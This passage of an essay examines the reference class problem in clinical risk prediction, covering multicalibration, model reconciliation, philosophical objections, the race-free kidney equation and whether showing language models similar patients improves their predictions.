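More than one model can be multicalibrated for the same classes. Suppose the program had started from a rule that predicted 2% for patients of Ana's surgeon and about 5% for everyone else. If that surgeon's patients have the same mix of ages and kidney disease as other surgeons' patients, the corrected model will still match the observed rates in all three classes, but Ana's estimate will be 10.9% instead of 13.9%. Adding the surgeon's patients as a fourth class would rule out the first model, but other pairs of models would still differ because of features that neither of these two uses.

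Roth and Tolbert therefore separate two problems. The *individual reference class problem* is the one Ana began with, and they accept that statistics cannot solve it. The *reference class problem at scale* concerns whole models. It arises when two models are both ε-consistent with every class in a collection, but

$$P\big(|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|>\varepsilon\big)\ge\varepsilon$$

With ε at 5%, this means the models differ by more than five percentage points for at least one patient in 20. Roth and Tolbert's example is a hospital that sends nurses to the homes of the patients most likely to be readmitted. If two equally good models disagreed this much, who got a nurse would depend on which model the hospital chose, and the hospital would have no good reason to prefer either.

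Roth and Tolbert argue that the second problem is easier than the first, even though it involves thousands of uncertain predictions at once, because with enough patients the disagreement provides a test.

### The Reconcile procedure

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein call their method Reconcile. It takes two models and a set of patients whose outcomes are known, and repeats the following steps:

1. Find the patients for whom the two estimates differ by more than a set tolerance, such as five points. If they are less than a set share of all patients, such as 5%, stop.
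2. Split these patients into those for whom the first model's estimate is higher and those for whom the second model's is.
3. In each part, compare each model's average estimate with the share of patients who had a complication.
4. Find the model and the part with the largest error, counting both the size of the gap and the number of patients. Add the gap to that model's estimates for everyone in that part.
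5. Go back to the first step with the corrected model.

The test depends on the split in the second step. Across all the disputed patients, the models could have the same average prediction, because one is higher for some patients and lower for others. Within one part, the same model is always higher by more than five points, so the averages differ by more than five points. The observed rate cannot be within 2.5 points of both averages, so at least one model is wrong about that part. The test shows this without anyone deciding beforehand which features make patients similar.

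Take two models for a riskier operation than Ana's, with records of 10,000 patients. For 3,000 of them, the first model gives a risk of 10% and the second gives 20%. The models thus predict 300 and 600 complications. In fact 540 of these patients had one, a rate of 18%. The first model is eight points too low and the second is two points too high, so the program raises the first model's estimates for these patients by eight points. Its Brier score falls by

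$$0.30\times0.08^2=0.00192$$

This is the (q − r)² term from the proof that narrower groups predict better, multiplied by the group's share of all patients. Correcting the second model instead would have lowered its score by only 0.00012. The two models' predictions for these 3,000 patients are now two points apart, which is within the tolerance, so the program moves on to any other patients on whom the models still disagree.

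The corrected model is a different type from the one the developer trained. If it began as a logistic regression, it is now a logistic regression plus a rule that adds eight points whenever the other model's estimate is much higher. Roth and colleagues say this is how the procedure gets around the familiar finding that equally accurate models often disagree about individuals. Developers usually look for the best model of a fixed type, and several models of that type may be equally good, but Reconcile is not limited to that type.

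A correction also applies to everyone in the disputed part, whether or not they needed it. If some of those 3,000 patients really had a 10% risk, the first model was right about them before the correction and is wrong afterwards. The score still improves because more patients gain than lose, or because the gains are larger than the losses.

### What the theorem promises

Roth and Tolbert's theorem applies to any two models, a tolerance ε and a small failure probability δ. Reconcile produces a new version of each model, and any model it changes gets a better Brier score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new models differ by more than ε for at most a share ε of people. The number of patients needed is at most proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε⁵.

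The number of patients needed for the reconciliation does not depend on how complicated the models are or how many features they use. A developer could add every laboratory result and every line of a patient's notes without needing more patients for this step. Training good models on all those features may take far more data.

In Roth and Tolbert's illustration, both models start with a Brier score of at most 0.1, and the aim is for them to agree within five points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. They put the number of rounds at 800 and the number of patients at about 34,000, using a refinement that reuses the same data across rounds. Both figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the requirements grow without being firm limits. The 2023 paper by Roth and colleagues gives a bound on the rounds with its constant included:

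$$\text{rounds}\le\frac{16\,(B_1+B_2)}{\alpha\varepsilon^2}$$

B₁ and B₂ are the starting Brier scores, and α is the share of patients on whom the models may still disagree. With both scores at 0.1 and both α and ε at 0.05, this comes to 25,600 rounds, 32 times the figure in the illustration.

In practice the procedure takes far fewer rounds than the bound. The bound allows for rounds in which a model is only 2.5 points off for 2.5% of patients, and correcting that error would improve its score by about 0.000016. The round in the example above improved the score by more than 100 times as much. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiments with Reconcile, using five datasets on topics such as income, credit and reoffending. In 4,517 runs it always finished within seven rounds, although the bounds ranged from 344 to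 5,256. Both models usually became more accurate, and the measured disagreement fell to zero in nearly all cases.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because Behzad and colleagues, who include Tolbert, counted two predictions as disagreeing only if they were more than 20 percentage points apart. By that standard, risks of 2% and 20% for Ana would agree. None of the datasets was medical, so the experiments also don't show how well the procedure works for events as rare as Ana's complication.

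With more than two models, the order of reconciliation affects the result. On one dataset, the same procedure gave an average squared error of 0.155 in one order and 0.146 in another. Reconciling a series of models did better than taking a majority vote, and it was much more robust when the researchers replaced some of the models with random guesses. But on the one dataset where the task was to predict a quantity, averaging the models' predictions gave smaller errors.

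Roth and colleagues also propose a way for outsiders to challenge a model. The developer sets aside a sample of patients, and anyone can name a group in which they think the model is wrong. A program corrects the model if the group is large enough and the error is real, and otherwise rejects the challenge. The developer can reuse the same sample for a very large number of challenges, because only a limited number can succeed before the model has no large errors left to correct.

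### Small groups and different hospitals

The theorem guarantees that the models agree, but not that they are correct. Roth and colleagues compare two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, before time began, God chose half of all days at random to be wet. Records of past weather look the same in both worlds, so no procedure that uses only those records can tell whether tomorrow's true probability of rain is 50% or is either 0% or 100%. Two models that both give 50% will pass every check that anyone can run, even in the second world, where both are wrong.

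Small groups pose a more practical problem. The corrected rule gives Ana's 25 closest matches a risk of 13.9%, though 20% of them had a complication. Many measures of multicalibration error multiply such a gap by the group's share of patients. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) points out that a small group can then look fine even when its predictions are badly off. The 25 matches are 0.25% of the patients, so their six-point gap would count about as much as a 0.2-point gap among the 800 kidney patients. The paper therefore also reports the error in the worst group without that weighting.

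Weighting the small groups more heavily would not help much by itself, because the 20% may be partly due to chance. A developer would need about 250 people like Ana to estimate their rate to within five percentage points. Such people account for 25 in every 10,000 operations, so the developer would need records of roughly 100,000 operations. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reports that the data needed for multicalibration grow with 1/ε³, where ε is the error tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes about eight times as many patients.

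The patients used for checking must also come from the population that the aid serves, and Roth and colleagues require that neither model was trained on them. Two models might agree on 95% of patients at a large hospital where most are under 60, but disagree far more often at a clinic for older people. The guarantee would still hold at the hospital even if all the patients like Ana were in the remaining 5%.

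Even the right hospital's records can mislead if doctors act on the predictions. Suppose an aid correctly predicts a 20% risk for a group of patients, and surgeons respond with precautions that bring the rate down to 12%. The model now seems to overestimate risk. If a developer lowers its estimates to match, the next patients may get fewer precautions. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical* (2026) addresses this by comparing predictions with what would have happened without the treatment. Nobody can observe that outcome for treated patients, so the check needs the same assumptions about confounding as the comparisons in the previous section.

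### Hu's objection

The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, doubts that calibration in any chosen set of groups can establish what a score means for one person. She criticizes the common fairness argument that if risk scores are calibrated among both Black and white people, a given score "means the same thing" whoever receives it, and a judge or doctor can take it at face value.

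Hu replies that real people belong to many groups. In her example, an algorithm gives people who differ in race, age and sex a risk score of 8, which should correspond to a probability of 80%. One of these people is Emily, a white woman aged 20.

| People with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| White | 80% |
| Aged 20 | 80% |
| White and aged 20 | 80% |
| Female | 67.5% |
| White, female and aged 20 | 70% |

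The scores are calibrated by race, by age and by both together. They are not calibrated by sex, since 92.5% of men with a score of 8 have the outcome. So a score of 8 means 80% for Emily as a white person or as a 20-year-old, but 67.5% as a woman. Interpreting the score for Emily herself requires knowing which group is the right one for her. Hu argues that writers who say calibrated scores mean the same thing have assumed an answer to the reference class problem without defending it.

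The chosen groups would also have to work for everyone. Calibration by race would be enough only if race captured all the relevant information about every person scored, so that learning someone's age or disability would never change the estimate. The right class probably differs from person to person, and a chosen set of groups is unlikely to include them all.

Hu thinks that checking more groups does not remove the difficulty. Any imperfect model makes errors about some people, and one could define a group of exactly those people, in which the model will be miscalibrated. Only a perfect predictor can therefore be calibrated in every group. Hu accepts that multicalibration and the work of Roth and colleagues may make predictions more accurate, but she thinks they settle what a score means only to the extent that they solve the reference class problem.

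Discovering a general method for finding each person's right class would not help either. Anyone who had such a method could look up the rate in Emily's class and would not need calibration to interpret her score.

Hu also considers the more modest claim that scores mean the same thing for women as a group as they do for men. She calls this "cold comfort" to the person being scored. An algorithm scores individuals, and Emily gains little from knowing that its errors about women balance out.

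### How far the objection reaches

Part of the objection, the claim that only perfect predictions would do, depends on groups that nobody could use. Assembling the group of people about whom a model is wrong requires knowing their outcomes, as does assembling Eric's group of jaundiced patients without hepatitis. Multicalibration covers only groups that a program can identify from the records beforehand. If Emily belongs to a group that no one can recognise until later, that group's rate cannot improve her estimate today.

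This view also partly helps with Emily's case. If the developer adds sex and its combinations with race and age to the collection, the model will have to stop giving all these people the same score, and Emily's estimate will move to 70%. Hu can answer that Emily has other features too. A defender of the view must then reply that the developer should keep adding features while there are enough data to measure their effect. This improves the estimate but never shows that it is the right one for her.

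Roth and colleagues discuss someone in this position, a man called Kasey. Two reconciled models agree about 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%. Roth and colleagues admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. They reply that few people are in his situation, so society can treat them with more care. A panel of experts could examine each case, or the decision-maker could use whichever estimate is better for Kasey.

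The first suggestion would suit Ana if the aid reported that the models disagree, because her doctor could then spend more time on her case. The second works for a prisoner who wants parole or a customer who wants cheap insurance, because a low risk estimate is to their advantage. No estimate favours Ana in this way. If the aid shows her the lower estimate and it is wrong, she may have an operation that she would otherwise have refused.

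Ana could also lose out when the models' estimates count as agreeing. With a tolerance of five points, estimates of 8% and 12% agree, but one is below her 10% threshold and the other is above it. Behzad and colleagues mention a variant of Reconcile, by Du and colleagues, that also makes the models agree on the best action for each person. That is closer to what Ana needs, though the developer would have to know her threshold or cover a range of thresholds.

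Hu is right that multicalibration does not tell Emily or Ana which class is theirs, as Roth and Tolbert acknowledge. But it can spare them errors that a developer could have found. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example of a model that is calibrated overall and does no harm on average when doctors use it to decide whom to treat. Yet patients would do better if doctors treated all of the women and none of the men. Checking the model separately for each sex would reveal this. A multicalibrated model also suits people with different priorities. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* notes that a program can convert such a model's predictions into nearly optimal decisions for many ways of weighing errors. These benefits are averages over groups, as are almost all the benefits an aid could offer Ana.

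### Tests on patients' records

Adjusting a model for the whole population can make it worse for some groups. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* describes models that predict which older patients will stay in hospital longer than they need to. The researchers applied Platt scaling, a standard adjustment that treats all patients' predictions alike. Calibration improved overall, but the differences between groups grew.

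In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025), Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues tested multicalibration on two datasets from Boston emergency departments, covering 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital. The models predicted whether the hospital would admit a patient. The researchers corrected the models in two ways, one for race, ethnicity and gender separately and the other for combinations such as Asian women. They repeated the experiment 100 times, each time training on a random half of the data and testing on the other half.

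| Average calibration error across the combined groups | Beth Israel | Boston Children's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 8.3 points | 11.1 points |
| Corrected for each trait separately | 7.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Corrected for combinations | 6.5 points | 8.0 points |

The AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its original value, so the improvement barely changed how well the models ranked patients. But the remaining errors are large. Lett and colleagues had set the program a tolerance of one point, and the models were still off by 6.5 and 8 points on average among new patients. Some of this error is probably due to chance, because some groups had few visits.

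The smallest groups may have gained nothing. To avoid fitting noise, the program ignored any combination of group and risk level that made up less than 0.1% of the sample. Boston Children's had only 28 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients. After the researchers halved the data and divided it by gender, too few visits would usually have been left to correct.

The outcome was also a decision that doctors made. At Beth Israel, 39% of visits by white patients ended in admission, compared with 14% of visits by Black patients. Differences in age or illness may explain much of that gap, but if unequal treatment explains some of it, a model that matches each group's observed rate will reproduce the inequality.

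A developer can also build the requirement into training instead of correcting a finished model. Suttaket and Kok (2025), in *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization*, did this for models that predict when an event will happen. For each group on a list made in advance, the average predicted chance of remaining event-free has to match the observed share at every point in time, allowing for patients whose records end early. On three medical datasets, their model was better calibrated than four alternatives, both overall and within groups, and had the best balance between calibration and ranking.

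Results outside patient care also suggest that such corrections are often worth making. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* applied the idea to models that predict whether a genetic variant causes disease, closing gaps in reliability between types of variant and raising the AUROC of several models. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that correction usually reduced multicalibration error, though on one dataset the ordinary model had so little error that correction could barely improve it.

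A hospital that already uses a model may first want to know where it goes wrong. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for this. It is narrower than multicalibration because it checks a limited number of groups. A random forest trained on outcomes sorts patients into "pockets" of people who are alike in what predicts the outcome, much as Salmon would have wanted. The researchers then compare the model's average prediction with the observed rate in each pocket, using patients whose data was not used to form the pockets.

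They tested the audit on APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to predict deaths. Earlier studies had found that it overestimates mortality. The audit traced much of this error to a low-risk group that made up half of the scored stays and had a predicted mortality more than twice the observed rate. It found weaker evidence of the same error in a group of mostly ventilated patients, and none in a moderate-risk group. In artificial data based on a programme that selects patients for extra care, the audit found no detectable error overall, because the score's underestimates of illness in the sickest groups cancelled out its overestimates in the others.

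Modenesi and colleagues report which groups are too small to test instead of merging them into larger ones. They test a group only if it has at least 100 patients and the model predicts at least ten events among them. Ana's 25 closest matches would be too few. Her surgeon's 150 patients would be enough, but if the model gave each of them the overall risk of 5%, it would predict only 7.5 complications, so this group would not be tested either.

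## The view that the right class depends on the purpose and on values

Lett and colleagues corrected their emergency department models for race, ethnicity and gender. They could have chosen language or home address instead, and they could not have determined from the hospitals' records which groups mattered most. Defenders of the fifth view think the same is true of every choice of reference class. In their view, data can show the complication rate in any group Ana belongs to, but the reason for using one group over another has to come from the estimate's purpose and what the people affected by it care about.

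### Similar in what respect?

The classic argument comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, in an essay of 1972 that later appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). Suppose two patients count as similar if they have some property in common. Any two patients do, so everyone is similar to everyone. Counting shared properties doesn't help either. If belonging to any group counts as a property, then in a world of n things, any two of them share exactly

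$$2^{\,n-2}$$

properties. If the world held only Ana, Ben and Carla, for example, Ana and Ben would both belong to two groups, the pair of them and the group of all three. Ana and Carla would also share two, as would Ben and Carla. With 10,000 patients the number is enormous, but it is still the same for every pair.

Goodman argued that counting only the important properties doesn't settle which things are similar, because importance changes with the context and with people's interests. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and a passenger cares about where they are going. Nobody can say which two bags are most alike without knowing who is asking and why. Once someone says how two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. Saying that Ana and Ben are similar in having diabetes just means that they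 both have diabetes.

Hahn and Chater applied this criticism to case-based reasoning. A developer who says that a program retrieves "similar patients" tells a doctor very little unless the developer also lists the features and their weights.

The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1977 how much can depend on those weights. In his model, the similarity of a to b is

$$s(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A\setminus B)-\beta f(B\setminus A)$$

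where f measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term covers features that a and b share, the second covers those only a has, and the third covers those only b has. Take two more invented patients. Dan shares Ana's age band, diabetes and reduced kidney function but has four other illnesses. Eva shares two of Ana's three features and has no other illness. If every feature and every weight counts as 1, Dan scores 3 − 4 = −1 and Eva scores 2 − 1 = 1, so Eva is more like Ana. If shared features count five times as much, Dan scores 11 and Eva 9, so Dan is.

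People seem to shift these weights without noticing. Tversky asked one group which pair of countries was more similar, West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, and 67% chose the Germanys. He asked another group which pair was more different, and 70% also chose the Germanys. He proposed that people attend more to shared features when judging similarity and more to distinctive ones when judging difference.

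Tversky also reported that similarity depends on the other options presented. When he asked which of three countries was most like Austria, 49% chose Sweden if the others were Hungary and Poland, but only 14% did if the others were Hungary and Norway. This result has held up less well. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, pointed out that people who think Austria resembles a Nordic country may split between Sweden and Norway when both are options. They repeated the experiments with larger samples and a preregistered plan, and found an average effect of 4.75 percentage points. When they had people rank all the options, which removes the splitting, they found no sign of an effect.

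The case for the fifth view therefore rests mainly on Goodman's argument, which doesn't depend on experiments. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accepted that similarity is often flexible and that his critique could be very damaging, but argued that the act of comparing two things systematically determines which respects are relevant. That may justify psychologists in studying similarity, but it is less useful to a developer, because doctors could all compare patients in the same way and still attend to features that don't predict complications.

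Salmon's followers have a better answer, because they specify how patients must be similar. Two patients are similar if they share the features that predict the outcome. A defender of the fifth view can agree, and add that predicting a complication is itself a purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a drug would help Ana has a different purpose and needs to compare her with different patients.

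### Would another meaning of probability help?

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of the reference class problem arise for every major interpretation of probability, not only the one that treats a probability as a rate in a group.

| What a probability is taken to be | What someone still has to choose |
| --- | --- |
| The share of a group with the outcome | The group |
| The share of equally possible cases | How to divide up the possibilities |
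| The support that evidence gives a claim | The evidence, and the terms for describing it |
| The tendency of a physical set-up | The conditions that define the set-up |
| A degree of belief | The facts that the belief should follow |

Some versions of these theories escape the reference class problem, but Hájek thought they did so by failing to explain why anyone should act on a probability. For instance, some theorists define probability as degree of belief and require only that a person's beliefs be consistent. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, notes that someone could then be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they were 1% sure that it won't. An aid built on this theory could give Ana any figure.

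Hájek distinguished two problems. The metaphysical problem is that Ana seems to have a single true risk, yet each group gives a different figure. He proposed to remove it by treating *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion. Ana's risk given reduced kidney function is 12%, and her risk given that she is over 70 is 8%. Both statements are true, just as a town can be 12 miles from one city and 8 miles from another. The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities she should act on, and Hájek conceded that his proposal does not solve it.

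A similar dispute has arisen in medicine. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, asked what it means for a doctor to apply a study's rate to one patient. Suppose 3% of a population have a heart attack within ten years. The patient's own tendency to have one may be quite different, since rates in common subgroups range from below 1% to over 50%. Fuller concluded that the doctor should read the 3% as a *credence*, a degree of belief that is reasonable given the evidence. He thought this also restored a proper role for clinical judgement.

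Devanesan agrees that 3% is a reasonable credence for a doctor who knows nothing else. But a doctor usually knows more, perhaps that the patient smokes or has diabetes, and then faces the reference class problem. Calling the conflicting rates credences doesn't explain how to combine them. Clinical judgement could combine them only if it followed some process guided by evidence, and Devanesan complains that Fuller never says what that process is.

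Devanesan argues that the answer depends on causes. If a patient takes two drugs, their effects might add up, cancel out or do harm together. A doctor can't tell which from the separate success rates and needs a model of how the drugs interact. Without one, in Devanesan's view, there is no rational credence to adopt. That seems too strict for Ana, who has to decide even if no one has studied how her surgeon does with kidney patients. Still, the point helps to limit the fifth view, because whether a good surgeon lowers the risk for someone with failing kidneys is a question of fact that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

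### Choosing a method for a job

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) goes further than Hájek and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this account, every probability comes from a prediction method, and someone has to choose which facts about the situation the method keeps and which rule turns those facts into a number. This applies even to gambling. The usual roulette odds ignore how the ball is moving, and in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the results better.

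Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because that was the rate among women with a certain gene mutation. Höltgen thinks she was right to call it her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on the doctors' method. Choosing a class would not have fully determined the number, because two datasets can give different rates for the same description.

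A method is good if its predictions add up. Höltgen calls a method calibrated on a set of people if their predicted risks sum to the number who have the outcome, which is ε-consistency with no gap allowed. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so Höltgen advises choosing one that can be expected to be calibrated on the sets of interest. A hospital planning beds for all 10,000 patients can give everyone a risk of 5% and correctly expect 500 complications. A kidney clinic that did the same for its 800 patients would expect 40 complications but see 96.

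For decisions, the sets that matter are those in which people have the same things at stake. Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated on such sets, the total benefit people get from their choices equals the total they expect. Ana's two simple rules show how this can decide between classes. Suppose all 10,000 past patients had shared her 10% threshold, so that one complication outweighs the benefit of ten operations. Then suppose they had all been more cautious, with a 5% threshold, so that one complication outweighs the benefit of twenty. The last column shows the benefit minus the harm, counting the benefit of each operation as one unit.

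| Threshold | Rule | Would have the operation | Complications | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Kidney function | 9,200 | 404 | 5,160 |
| 10% | Age | 10,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 5% | Kidney function | 9,200 | 404 | 1,120 |
| 5% | Age | 7,000 | 260 | 1,800 |

Even when the records are the same, sorting patients by kidney function is better for people who would accept a 10% risk, and sorting them by age is better for cautious people. An aid could use both features, but every aid has to leave something out, and the best thing to leave out depends on what its users want.

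Someone also has to decide which sets matter. Höltgen describes how probabilities work but does not say whose interests should count. A hospital manager may care about the total for the year, an insurer about its own customers, and Ana about people facing her choice. If no one with influence over the aid cares about a small group of patients, the aid's predictions for that group can be badly wrong and still pass every test the developer runs.

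The account also works best for people who make many similar decisions. Höltgen admits that when someone makes only a few serious choices, such as how to treat breast cancer, they can't expect the predictions to balance out. A method's good record still gives some reason to trust it, but Höltgen suggests that people may sensibly be more cautious in such cases. Ana will probably have this operation only once, so she can't count on errors evening out the way her surgeon can over hundreds of patients.

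### When a correct rate is the wrong one to use

People sometimes object to a reference class even when its rate is accurate. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) retells a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. As he walked through the club, a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. He patiently suggested that she try one of the attendants, who were all in uniform.

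Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were. Suppose there were 30 Black attendants and 5 Black members in the building. Then 86% of the Black people there were attendants, and the woman's guess would have been good if she had known nothing else. But none of the Black people out of uniform were attendants. Chang and colleagues conclude that she used the wrong reference class, since dress was a much better guide than race.

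That explanation makes the woman's error statistical, but it leaves open whether her guess would have been acceptable if the attendants had worn ordinary clothes. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020), argues that it could still be wrong, because the evidence a person needs before taking something for granted depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Here the harm falls on the person misjudged. A Black member might put up with one such mistake, but he is likely to face them throughout his life because many strangers rely on the same generalisation.

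Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), doubts that the moral harm a belief might do changes how much evidence it needs. She thinks that what is wrong with a morally objectionable belief can be explained by flaws in the person's reasoning or in the wider understanding behind it. For example, someone who assumes that a Black man in a club is a member of staff may be overlooking evidence in front of her, or may have a distorted picture of who belongs there.

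The two accounts imply different safeguards for a decision aid. If Bolinger is right, a rate based on race might be good enough for offering someone a free check-up but not for refusing them an operation. If Gardiner is right, the priority is to look for a more informative feature that race was standing in for, like the uniform.

Courts sometimes refuse to use group rates, as the appeal court did in Shonubi's case when it demanded specific evidence of how much heroin he had carried. *The Specific Evidence Rule* argues that this demand is a political decision that expresses respect for personal autonomy and that no scientific finding requires. A statistician could not meet the demand by narrowing the class until it contained only the defendant, because a class of one lacks the generality that makes statistics useful. Ana has less reason than Shonubi to want such a rule, because strangers'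 records are the best help she can get, while he stood to lose years of freedom because of what strangers had done.

### Race and the kidney equation

A 2021 change in American kidney medicine shows what harm leaving out a feature for moral reasons can do, and to whom. Doctors measure kidney function by the *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The standard equation from 2009 used creatinine, age, sex and race. It multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the original studies had, on average, a higher measured GFR at the same creatinine level.

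In Salmon's terms, race was statistically relevant. But race is a social category, many people don't fit neatly into a yes-or-no box, and the higher estimates could delay specialist care for Black patients. In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. Lesley Inker and colleagues developed the equation and compared it with the old one in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021).

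| | Old equation, with race | New equation, without race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median error, Black patients | 3.7 too high | 3.6 too low |
| Median error, other patients | 0.5 too high | 3.9 too high |
| Estimates within 30% of the measured value, Black patients | 85% | 87% |
| Estimates within 30% of the measured value, other patients | 90% | 87% |

The errors are in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. Accuracy fell mostly for other patients. For Black patients, the error stayed about the same size but changed direction, which matters a great deal near a cut-off. In the United States, patients can begin to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR is 20 or lower. For a 71-year-old woman with a creatinine level of 2.6 milligrams per decilitre, the old equation gave a GFR of 20.7 if she was Black and 17.8 if she was not. The new equation gives 19.1 either way,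 so a Black woman with these results now qualifies and previously didn't. For a woman of the same age who is not Black and has a creatinine level of 2.4, the result rose from 19.7 to 21.1, so she no longer qualifies.

James Diao and colleagues estimated the wider effects in *National Projections for Clinical Implications of Race-Free Creatinine-Based GFR Estimating Equations* (2023), using health surveys of 44,360 people.

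| If doctors followed guidelines | Black adults | Other adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis of chronic kidney disease | 434,000 gain one | 5.51 million lose one |
| Referral to a kidney specialist | 41,800 gain one | 75,800 lose one |
| Eligibility to donate a kidney | 246,000 lose it | 3.96 million gain it |
| Reduced doses of medication | 222,000 start | 1.47 million stop |

Whether a change in a patient's estimated kidney function helps them depends on the decision being made. A lower estimate can get a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also stop someone from donating a kidney to a relative or lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug. Neither an overestimate nor an underestimate is safe for every purpose, yet laboratories normally report one number for all of them.

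To correct past decisions, the transplant system began requiring hospitals in January 2023 to find Black patients whom the old equation had held back and credit them with the waiting time they had missed. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024 more than 14,300 people had received credit, an average of two years each. Because donated kidneys are scarce, moving these patients up the waiting list moved others down. Defenders of the policy can reply that the others had been ahead only because of the old equation.

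A multicalibrated model that listed race among its groups would have had to correct the new equation's errors, which would have reintroduced race. The task force accepted those errors to get an equation that treats patients alike whatever their race. Better measurement can reduce such errors without using race. Inker and colleagues also tested a race-free equation that adds cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle. Race had partly stood in for something that this second blood test could measure more directly. About nine in ten of the equation's estimates fell within 30% of the measured value in both groups.

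### Can anyone pick the class that suits them?

If the purpose decides the class, a hospital that earns money from operations could tell Ana that its purpose is to reflect the skill of its surgeons, and quote her the 2%. An insurer that wants to avoid paying could quote the 20%. Goodman's argument makes this worry more serious, because Ana will always share some feature with patients who did well.

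The usual reply is that a purpose constrains the choice of class if people fix the purpose before they see the rates. Evers and Lakens registered their analysis before collecting data, so nobody could suspect them of choosing the test that gave the answer they wanted. A hospital could likewise write down the outcome, the time span, the harms it will count and the features it will use, and only then calculate Ana's risk. If the stated purpose is to help patients decide whether to have the operation, the features should include anything known beforehand that bears on their risk. The hospital could not then drop kidney function just because including it gave a figure that might put patients off.

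People can choose which question an estimate should answer, but the data also limit which estimates they can defend. If the hospital quoted the surgeon's 2% to all its kidney patients, it would predict 16 complications among the 800 patients in the records, when there were actually 96.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, a purpose rarely determines a single class. The purpose of helping Ana decide rules out using the 5% figure for everyone, since that figure ignores all she has told the aid, but it doesn't settle whether 25 close matches are enough or how to combine them with her surgeon's record. Those are statistical questions, which the earlier views address more fully. Second, committing to a purpose early doesn't make it a good one. A hospital could decide years ahead to aim at filling its operating theatres, and follow that purpose consistently with every patient.

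## Whether showing a language model similar cases improves its predictions

The five views differ on which past patients resemble Ana, but they share the assumption that the right ones would improve her estimate. Many developers of language model aids assume the same. For example, *AI Based Clinical Decision-Making Tool for Neurologists in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes an aid that uses cosine similarity and a general-purpose embedding to find the five past cases closest to a new patient. The aid then uses these cases to improve the model's scores for outcomes such as death. Researchers can test whether this helps by running the same model on the same patients with and without the past cases.

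### A promising result for brain tumours

Anil and colleagues reported one of the more encouraging tests in *Leveraging dynamic prompting for outcome prediction of cancer patients* (2026). They had records from one centre for 503 people with breast cancer and 475 with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Llama 3, an open language model, used notes from the first 180 days after diagnosis to predict whether each patient would live past five years for breast cancer or 14 months for glioma. The new method used embeddings to find similar patients whose outcomes were known, then put their notes and outcomes into the prompt before the new patient's notes.

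*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* gives the AUROC for two sizes of model, measured in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts:

| | Full notes, no examples | Summaries, five similar patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glioma, 70 billion parameters | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| Glioma, 8 billion parameters | 0.748 | 0.775 |
| Breast cancer, 70 billion parameters | 0.765 | 0.741 |
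| Breast cancer, 8 billion parameters | 0.743 | 0.791 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Even that one doesn't show that similarity helped, because the two columns differed in several ways that could each have raised the score. The prompt with examples had different instructions, which explained what the two permitted answers meant. It included patients with known outcomes, who might have helped the model even if they had nothing in common with the new patient. It also replaced the full notes with summaries written by another model.

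Examples can probably help even when they aren't similar to the case at hand. A model may not know how common an outcome is, or where to draw the line between a good prognosis and a poor one. *Cancer type, stage and prognosis assessment from pathology reports using LLMs* (2025) reports that a model tended to give extreme prognoses, either too optimistic or too severe. The researchers therefore added the average survival time for each type of cancer to the prompt, along with four examples of good prognoses and four of poor ones.

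### Changing one thing at a time

Pengyu Zhan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, who compared these results, ran their own experiment to separate the possible causes. They knew of no earlier study that had tested this method of clinical prediction against randomly chosen examples.

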